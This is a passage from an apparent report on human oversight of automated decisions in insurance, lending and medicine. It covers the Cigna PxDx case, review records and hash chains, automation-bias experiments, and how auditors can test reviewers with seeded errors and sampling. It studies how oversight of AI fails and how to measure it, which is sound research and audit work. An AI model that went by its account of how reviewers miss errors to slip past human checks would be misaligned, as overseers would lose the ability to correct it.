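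Records also determined which patients could bring that claim. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the patients had none on file. The three patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their PxDx claims. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining patients. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

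Legislators have moved faster, though many of their laws are about AI in general. A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 requires a physician or other suitable professional to review decisions on medical necessity in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health scheme for older people, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Becker's (2026), in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, lists seven states that restricted insurers' use of AI in 2026. One is Colorado, where *House Bill 26-1139* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) applies from January 2027. It requires insurers' AI systems to keep audit logs and a competent clinician to review and approve each denial on medical grounds.

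Cigna denies that PxDx is AI or even an algorithm, so it could argue that such laws do not cover PxDx. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) avoids this problem by not mentioning AI. Since July 2026, a medical director in Arizona must individually review every denial based on medical necessity, including denials of bills that arrive after treatment, and must use independent judgement. The law does not require insurers to record what the medical director read or for how long, so an inspector would still depend on whatever logs the insurer kept.

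Arizona has also stopped requiring an insurer's medical director to sign letters that deny advance approval for treatment. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that insurers must still keep internal records identifying the doctor responsible. This arrangement seems sensible, because the signature on van Terheyden's letter revealed little about the review.

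### Should agreeing with the AI need a reason?

Many organisations ask reviewers to justify overrides but not confirmations. That rule would have required no justification for any of the PxDx denials, because the doctor agreed with the software in each one. It also makes agreement the easier choice. A tired credit officer who can confirm a refusal with one click, but must write a paragraph to override it, will confirm some refusals she doubts.

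Requiring a paragraph for every case takes a lot of time. If the bank's reviewers handle 400 cases a day, one extra minute on each adds almost seven hours of work. A better requirement would depend on the possible harm. A refusal should need a written reason whether or not the AI recommended it, and so should a large loan, since the borrower may be unable to repay it. For a small, routine loan, a note of the documents checked could be enough.

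A record is more useful if reviewers enter their own view before they see the AI's, because an auditor can then see when the AI changed a reviewer's mind. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents that works this way. Reviewers complete their own evaluation, then see it side by side with the AI's, and can annotate the AI's reasoning. The paper demonstrates the tool on one research paper and does not test whether reviewers decide better with it. The next section covers experiments on that question.

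The method takes time, because the reviewer has to assess the whole case unaided. Some reviewers will type a placeholder to get to the AI's answer. The method would also fail at the bank currently, because the officer sees only applications the AI recommends refusing, so she knows its recommendation before she opens the file. To hide it, the bank would have to mix in applications the AI recommends approving, and pay for reviewing those too. That is hard to justify for most loans, but a bank could do it for a random sample or for its largest loans.

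### Hash chains

A record is weak evidence if someone can secretly rewrite it after something goes wrong. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding another text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

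The software calculates the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint together:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the loan goes bad, and an executive who wants to blame the credit manager changes the second entry below to "Payroll did not answer". The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
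|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer escalates the case | 4f9a | 4f9a |
| 2 | Payroll confirms salary of €3,400 | c27e | 09d1 |
| 3 | Manager approves the loan | 81b3 | e65c |

Anyone who recalculates the chain finds that the second entry no longer produces c27e. If the executive replaces that fingerprint with 09d1, the third entry stops matching, because its fingerprint depends on the second. But someone with full control of the file can make the chain consistent again by recalculating everything from the change onwards. The bank therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint somewhere its staff cannot alter it, for example to an outside auditor every night. The auditor can then detect the change, because the altered chain ends in e65c instead of the 81b3 the auditor holds.

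A matching chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the fingerprint. It cannot show that the manager rang payroll, or that she recorded every call she made. It also cannot show who typed an entry; for that, the bank needs a login or digital signature that nobody else can use. The chain cannot restore the original text, so the bank also needs backups.

### Who may write, read and delete

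The software should record whatever it can observe, such as the model version, the output, the files opened and the times. The reviewer should write the reasons for the decision. Nobody should overwrite either part, so anyone who finds a mistake should add a correction instead. Reviewers and their managers should not run the storage.

Complaints staff and auditors need the full record of the cases they examine, but the sales department needs none of it. Since the records contain salaries, debts and employers' names, the bank should also log who reads them. Reviewers should write their reasons assuming the applicant may read them, because the GDPR lets her ask for her personal data, which includes opinions about her. The EU's Court of Justice decided in the 2017 *Nowak* case that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, it held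 that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but not normally who they were.

How long to keep the record is harder to decide. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but disputes can last much longer. In the Cigna case, Randall Rentsch, one of the two remaining patients, is suing over a refusal from February 2018, and his trial is due almost ten years later. The judge dismissed two of his claims as too late, partly because his own complaint mentioned a 2016 letter telling him about PxDx. Cigna then denied sending the letter, and probably only a surviving record can settle whether it did.

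The GDPR, however, allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and the mere possibility of a lawsuit does not justify keeping everything indefinitely. The bank could reasonably keep the record of an approval for the life of the loan plus the period in which somebody could sue, and the record of a refusal for the period in which the applicant could bring a claim. It can delete copies of payslips and letters sooner, once the decision no longer depends on them.

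Deleting an entry also breaks the hash chain. To avoid this, the bank can store the records separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain, so that it can delete a record and leave its fingerprint. The bank should mix a random secret into each record's fingerprint and delete the secret along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess the record's contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.

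The reviewers have privacy interests too, because a record of when an officer opened and closed each file also shows how she spent her working day. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees, and staff elsewhere in the EU are entitled to know what their employer collects and why. Times are also easy to misread, since an officer may leave a file open over lunch or properly settle a simple case in 40 seconds. The bank should not rank its officers by speed, as that would give them a reason to rubber-stamp. But an auditor looking for rubber-stamping does need figures for each officer. Using staff numbers instead of names can protect officers' privacy while allowing this check, if somebody outside their management holds the list of names and releases one only when a pattern needs explaining.

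### Defensive and formulaic reasons

Critics of detailed review records can argue that reviewers who know an auditor will read their reasons write them for the auditor. Some choose the decision that is easiest to justify, which is often the AI's. Others learn a phrase that nobody questions, such as "file reviewed, agree with recommendation". Reviewers can now ask a language model to write a convincing paragraph about a file they have not read.

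The objection is right that free text is worth little on its own. A better form has the reviewer record something another person can check, such as which document settled the matter or what the reviewer found that the AI had missed. The auditor can then compare the answer with the rest of the record. Even a detailed reason that cites the employer's letter is worth little if the officer never opened the letter. Stock phrases are also useful to an auditor, because 300 identical reasons in a week suggest that nobody was thinking about the cases, although the same fault may have kept recurring.

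Van Terheyden's second refusal shows why even a bad reason is useful. The first letter gave only the reason that the vitamin D test was not medically necessary, which left him little to argue with. After he appealed, another Cigna doctor wrote that his records did not show a previously documented deficiency. That was specific enough for him to see the flaw, because he could not have documented a deficiency without the test.

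Defensiveness is harder to prevent, because it depends on what managers do with the records. If the bank punishes only bad overrides, its officers will have the same reason as Poland's client advisers to agree with the AI, however good the form is. Examining wrongful refusals as closely as bad overrides would remove much of that incentive, but the bank would have to search for wrongful refusals, for instance by having a second officer reassess a sample of refusals.

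## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

A review record can show that a credit officer opened the employer's letter, but not how often officers notice that the AI is wrong. To measure that, researchers give reviewers cases with known answers and put errors into the AI's advice. In these studies reviewers caught anything from a fifth of the errors to most of them, and much of the difference seems to come from how easily they could check the advice.

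### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the physicians that the system had reached 96% accuracy in testing, but edited its advice by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

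In the first block the physicians were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. Their accuracy then fell along with the AI's, to 58% in the last block. They beat the AI in every block after the first, so they were overriding some of its bad advice. But half of the physicians also classified each sound before seeing the advice, and those unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so the advice was leading physicians away from answers they could reach alone.

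There were only two possible answers, so a correct answer in the last block meant rejecting the advice. The physicians therefore caught 58% of the errors, which is close to the 60% assumed for the better reviewer in the loan calculation and to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change. The physicians' confidence in their own judgement started falling before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians blamed themselves for the disagreements.

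The trial has limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. They had a recording and a few details about the patient, much less than a cardiologist would have. Real systems also rarely fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness may have affected the results. However, a slower decline would probably be harder to notice, especially on a busy ward.

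### Errors followed and errors missed

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

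An older experiment shows how average accuracy can hide this problem. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate.

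Yet the students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.7 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. All of the gain came from the 88 events on which the aid worked. On the 12 where it failed, the aided students got fewer than six right, while the unaided students got nearly all of them right. An employer who looked only at the total would conclude that the aid was a success and would not see that the people using it missed most of its mistakes.

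The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Warning reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little if they still don't look at the other instruments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

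In the study closest to the bank's situation, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group.

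These people rejected almost half of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, unlike some of the hiring managers the ICO described. But their rejections did not target the discrimination, probably because discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A credit officer may find one woman's loan refusal reasonable, and only somebody who compares hundreds of cases can tell that similar men got loans.

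Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Ten of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or whose trust fell sharply after they saw an error.

A fair objection to this research is that many participants had no reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their real work. When experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. The objection is weaker for the heart-sound and mammogram results, though nobody's health depended on the answers.

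### Does giving a view first help?

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's makes a better record and should make them think. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such prompts could reduce over-reliance, but the heart-sound trial found no overall benefit. In its last block, the physicians who had already given their own answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

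That difference is about one heart sound per person, with 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that the method does harm. It is better evidence that people can abandon an answer even after committing to it. Without the first answers, though, the researchers could not have shown that the physicians were capable of doing better. A bank could use first answers in the same way, but should not count on them to prevent errors.

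The information shown on the screen about the AI may matter more. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing the AI's record on past cases similar to the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. This fits the heart-sound trial, where the 96% figure gave physicians no information about the sound they were hearing. The bank could show its officer how often managers had overturned refusals of people who had recently changed jobs, which would give her a reason to doubt this refusal.

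### Does accountability help?

The best-known test suggests that accountability makes people check more carefully. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulation missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on pilots in a simulated cockpit, it made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whether or not the experiment had imposed accountability on them, and the same team's *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) links that feeling to fewer errors. The link may only mean that careful pilots both check more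 and feel more responsible.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

Reminding reviewers that they are responsible has less effect than making them justify their decisions to somebody. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants with an AI's recommendations. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. A line on the credit officer's screen saying "you are responsible for this decision" may therefore achieve little.

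These experiments may also not reflect every workplace. The researchers treated following bad advice as an error, so accountable participants had every reason to avoid it. Some staff answer only for overrides, as Poland's client advisers apparently did. In that case, stronger accountability could lead them to catch fewer errors.

### Are people and AI better together?

Until recently, the standard answer came from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone. On tasks that involved choosing between options, such as loan decisions, the latter gap was 0.27.

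The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate, both from one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
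| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to buy an AI system when it does the job better than their staff. But accuracy is an incomplete measure, because trivial and disastrous errors count the same. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she stops the worst mistakes.

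Later work suggests that the pessimism partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

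Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues later found that, when explanations were given, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone if people got no feedback, and 0.30 above it if they did. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so some other difference between the studies might be responsible. Still, it makes sense that an explanation helps mainly if people can learn when to believe it.

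People don't always learn much from feedback. In two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, which Khusainov (2026) reported for the Russian site Medical Insider, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with a new drug. An AI classified each patient as more or less likely to respond. After each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered, but they often kept following wrong classifications, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Patients recover for many reasons, so a single recovery is weak evidence of whether the AI was right. Feedback is even less useful to a credit officer, because a loan may take years to fail.

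Good results for AI-assisted work can also be mistaken for evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, covers a trial in which AI-drafted reports on heart ultrasounds were no worse than human ones, and the cardiologists checking them could not tell which were which. This result is encouraging about the drafts, but it doesn't show how many bad ones the cardiologists would have stopped.

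### Where review worked

The clearest recent success comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can rule for the creditor by default after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such rulings in Los Angeles and found that 4% should not have been granted and another 10% awarded too much money. Court staff there spend about four minutes on each case, and a file is about 55 pages long.

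The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements and quotes the passage in the file behind each answer. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half had the assistant. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
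| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than those without it and about a quarter faster. They also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. Those margins are too small to be statistically reliable, but the students did not obviously make the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues would predict that they would, because the AI was better than the unaided students on every requirement.

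Students using the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they missed a few that unaided students would have spotted. Their improvement came more from raising fewer false alarms than from finding more defects. Students with the assistant spotted 17 of 18 inflated claims, compared with 11 for those without it. The gain was smaller for cases that the court should have thrown out, where students with the assistant spotted nine of 11 and those without it spotted eight. The participants were beginners and had more time than court staff have, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a real courthouse.

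### Green's critique

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 insisted on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person judging a particular output, as the credit officer does, and not an analyst studying the whole system.

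His first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm don't reliably help and can make people trust wrong answers more.

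The second objection, which follows from the first, is that an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm it could not defend on its merits by promising that somebody will check the results. This would matter even if reviewers were somewhat better. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the tool is pointless unless it can change sentences, and that the court's doubts apply again if it does.

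Promising human oversight also shifts blame from the people who make and buy a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system. This is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though in Green's account the law helps create it.

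Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide. He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can mostly decide.
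- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Green proposes that any agency planning to rely on human reviewers must first show that they can do the job, by testing the arrangement with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before the system goes into use, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards.

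The proposal makes the people who choose the system responsible, as the Detroit case suggests they should be. But public approval can also give false comfort, because a city council that has read a reassuring report may be as easily satisfied as a court that trusts in judicial discretion. The approval stage also suits public agencies better than a private bank, where the nearest equivalents are the board and the regulator. The requirement to test reviewers first is easier to apply to a bank. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make such tests compulsory, citing an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

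### When can review work?

A defender of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still reject his conclusion for many kinds of decision. The defender would argue that review works if errors are visible, reviewers have evidence that does not come from the AI, and they have enough time and authority to act on it. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether the available interventions work.

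Much of the disagreement arises because reviewers are checking different things. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is true when the question is whether a defendant will reoffend, because nothing in the file settles it. Worledge and colleagues chose a task where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A student who sees the quoted sentence can confirm the date of the last payment in seconds. The bank's case contains both kinds of question. The officer can verify whether the applicant's salary is €3,400, but whether she will repay is a prediction, and an officer who second-guesses it may do no better than Green's judges.

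Visible errors and independent evidence are therefore the best-supported explanations for why reviewers catch errors, though the evidence must be easy to use. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate instruments in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The law students had the relevant quotation next to each recommendation. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They could compare its scores with what callers had told them and the county's records.

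The evidence is mixed on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that time pressure should in theory increase reliance on automation but that experimental results conflict, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, so time alone is not enough. Too little time may still prevent reviewers from catching errors. In the Los Angeles sample, court staff spent about four minutes on each case and rejected none of 92 requests for default judgment, though six had defects that should have led to rejection. The unaided students rejected most such cases, but they also had an explicit checklist, which may have helped as much as the extra time.

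These experiments provide less evidence about authority than about the other conditions, because participants could reject the AI's advice without asking anyone or upsetting a manager. Laboratory catch rates may therefore be too high for workplaces where overriding the AI has negative consequences for the reviewer. The argument that reviewers need authority is based on real failures such as Robodebt.

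## How can an auditor tell whether the oversight works?

Somebody has to test a bank's credit officers at work, because laboratory results cannot show how many errors those officers miss. An auditor can check whether the bank has procedures for oversight, whether staff follow them, and whether wrongful decisions become rarer or less harmful as a result. A bank can have good procedures and staff who follow them and still fail its applicants, because an officer can open every document, write a reason each time and miss most of the errors.

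Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist asks, for instance, whether the system has a stop button and whether reviewers have had training on automation bias. A checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can pass it. In an experiment, the auditor tests whether reviewers detect and correct bad outputs. That takes expertise, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and experimenting where its results are unclear. But well-documented oversight can get clear checklist results even if reviewers approve outputs without examining them, so for decisions that can do serious harm it seems safer to run the experiment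 anyway.

They also warn that, without testable standards, an organisation could claim afterwards that almost any arrangement was the best possible. The auditor should therefore set the pass mark before seeing the results.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes both kinds of evidence. Some of its boxes concern training, workloads and escalation, while others cover whether the organisation measures error detection and inserts simulated anomalies into reviewers' work. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance test. An institution can tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers catch few errors.

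Financial auditors have struggled with the same problem for years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, inspected 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 of them the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the company's internal controls (*Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms*, 2012). A later alert from PCAOB (2013) covered controls that consist of a manager's review. In its summary of the rules, Center for Audit Quality (2019) says that a signature on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective, and that asking management is not sufficient. The auditor has to look at how the reviewer investigated anything unusual.

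### A test for each requirement

To test the review record, the auditor picks past decisions at random and asks a colleague who knows nothing about them to reconstruct each one from the files. The colleague should be able to establish what the AI recommended, what the reviewer saw and which facts decided the outcome. The auditor then compares this account with evidence the reviewer did not write. At the bank, the auditor could run the archived version of the model on the stored data, or ask the employer's payroll office whether anyone called. If the colleague has to ask the credit manager to fill a gap, the record fails the test, because the manager now knows how the loan turned out.

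An escalation path needs an unannounced test. The auditor submits an invented application from someone in a probation period, preferably on a Friday afternoon when the credit manager is on leave. The auditor then records when each step happens, whether the refusal letter stays on hold, and whether the deputy picks up the case and after how long. Timing should stop only when somebody with authority has answered the officer's question. Robodebt's warnings often reached the right department, so Robodebt would have passed a test that ended on delivery.

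The auditor should also send a warning about the system as a whole, such as a report that it refuses too many women returning from maternity leave, and check whether the warning reaches someone who can suspend the system.

To test final responsibility, the auditor asks the named executive to show that they can stop the system, because an organisation chart is not evidence that they can. In a drill, the executive might discover that their login has expired or that only the provider can switch the software off. The auditor should also count the decisions that go out after the order to stop. If the bank sends 200 letters an hour and the stop takes 45 minutes, 150 more applicants get a letter.

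The EDPS checklist extends this power to reviewers, who should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An auditor can ask who last did so and what happened to them. If nobody ever has, the system may be very reliable, or staff may be afraid to halt it.

### Why an override rate needs an error rate

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 loan recommendations and reviewers override 50 of them. This 0.5% override rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. If 500 of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught at most 10% of the errors, and fewer if some overrides replaced good recommendations with bad ones.

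| Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that corrected an error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 500 | 50 | 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The auditor can estimate the number of errors by having experts re-examine a random sample. If they find 20 wrong recommendations in 400, the error rate is about 5%, and the full 10,000 plausibly contain between roughly 330 and 760 errors. Even if there are only 330, the reviewers caught no more than 15% of them.

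This works best for verifiable errors, such as outdated income data. The experts should not count a recommendation as wrong merely because they would have taken a different risk.

An override rate is still a useful warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the case. Under this approach, constant agreement is a reason to investigate, and the reviewer can respond with evidence of that assessment.

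### Seeded errors

Auditors can measure what reviewers catch more quickly by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases than by re-examining old ones. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The EDPS recommends this approach for keeping reviewers of automated decisions alert, partly because screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed the item.

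At the bank, the auditor could copy a closed file, change the name, swap in outdated income data and let the AI recommend refusal. The case then joins an officer's ordinary queue. Software has to intercept the officer's decision so that no letter goes out and no planted figure enters a real person's credit history. The bank should tell its staff that it runs such tests, but not when.

Suppose reviewers catch 33 of 60 seeded errors, or 55%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

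0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.55 ± 0.126

The true catch rate is therefore plausibly between about 42% and 68%. That is enough to reject a manager's claim that officers catch nine errors in ten, but the range is too wide to show whether last month's training helped. Halving the width would take four times as many cases, or 240. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so if three officers handled all 60 cases, the interval is too narrow to describe the whole department.

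Seeded errors are only informative if they resemble real ones. An auditor can check this by comparing the results from seeded errors with those from the experts' sample. If reviewers correctly override 50 recommendations and catch 55% of all errors, there should have been about 50 / 0.55 = 91 errors, of which they missed 41. If the experts' sample instead points to about 500 errors, the most likely explanation is that the seeded errors were much easier to spot. The frequency of seeded errors also matters, because reviewers who encounter one in every tenth file will look harder than they would if real errors turned up once in a hundred.

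The auditor should also plant cases in which the AI is right, to measure how often reviewers overturn good recommendations. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations with 500 errors, reviewers with a 55% catch rate correct 275 errors and leave 225. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they add 190 new errors, for a total of 415, only 85 fewer than with no reviewers. If they wrongly overturn 5%, the total rises to 700, which is 200 more than the bank would have with no reviewers, though the mistakes may differ in how much harm they do.

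The ICO's *Human review*, a page in the UK regulator's audit toolkit, suggests something similar called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to re-review decisions if one reviewer proves "rogue". An officer who misses 11 of 12 seeded errors has probably missed real ones too, and the bank should reopen some of her old cases before retraining her.

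### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who checks 300 random cases and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If a proportion *p* of all cases is faulty, the chance that 300 random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. When a sample contains no faults, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Among 10,000 loan decisions, a fault rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 100 faulty ones.

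The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%. Even with full detection, finding one fault among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

A clean overall result can also hide a problem that affects few people. If only ten of the 300 applicants had recently changed jobs, finding no faults in their files would still be compatible with a fault rate of up to 26% in that group. EDPS therefore advises organisations to choose samples that cover different groups and to check more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An auditor who does this must weight the results before estimating the overall rate, because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases.

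The checklist's example sampling rate, 10% of logs, is a poor guide by itself because small systems need a much larger share. A 10% sample of 10,000 decisions is 1,000, which is plenty, but a 10% sample of 50 is only five. If all five are clean, as many as 21 of the 50 could still be faulty at the same level of confidence.

Reviewers usually look at sampled decisions only after those decisions have taken effect, so the EDPS treats sampling as a limited safeguard. It wants organisations to use the findings to improve the system and reviewers' training, and to be open about how they choose the sample.

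### A second opinion and a stopwatch

The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle for critical decisions, and the parallel version also works as an audit method. The auditor gives a second officer a sample of decided cases, hiding both the first decision and the AI's recommendation, then studies the cases on which the two officers disagree. The EDPS checklist asks organisations to document how often reviewers agree and to have a formal way of breaking ties, with senior management as the last resort.

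Two officers can have a high agreement rate by chance. If each confirmed 95% of recommendations at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. The auditor should compare the actual agreement rate with the rate expected by chance and look separately at the cases where at least one officer wanted an override. Agreement also doesn't show that the officers are right, since both may have relied on the same outdated data.

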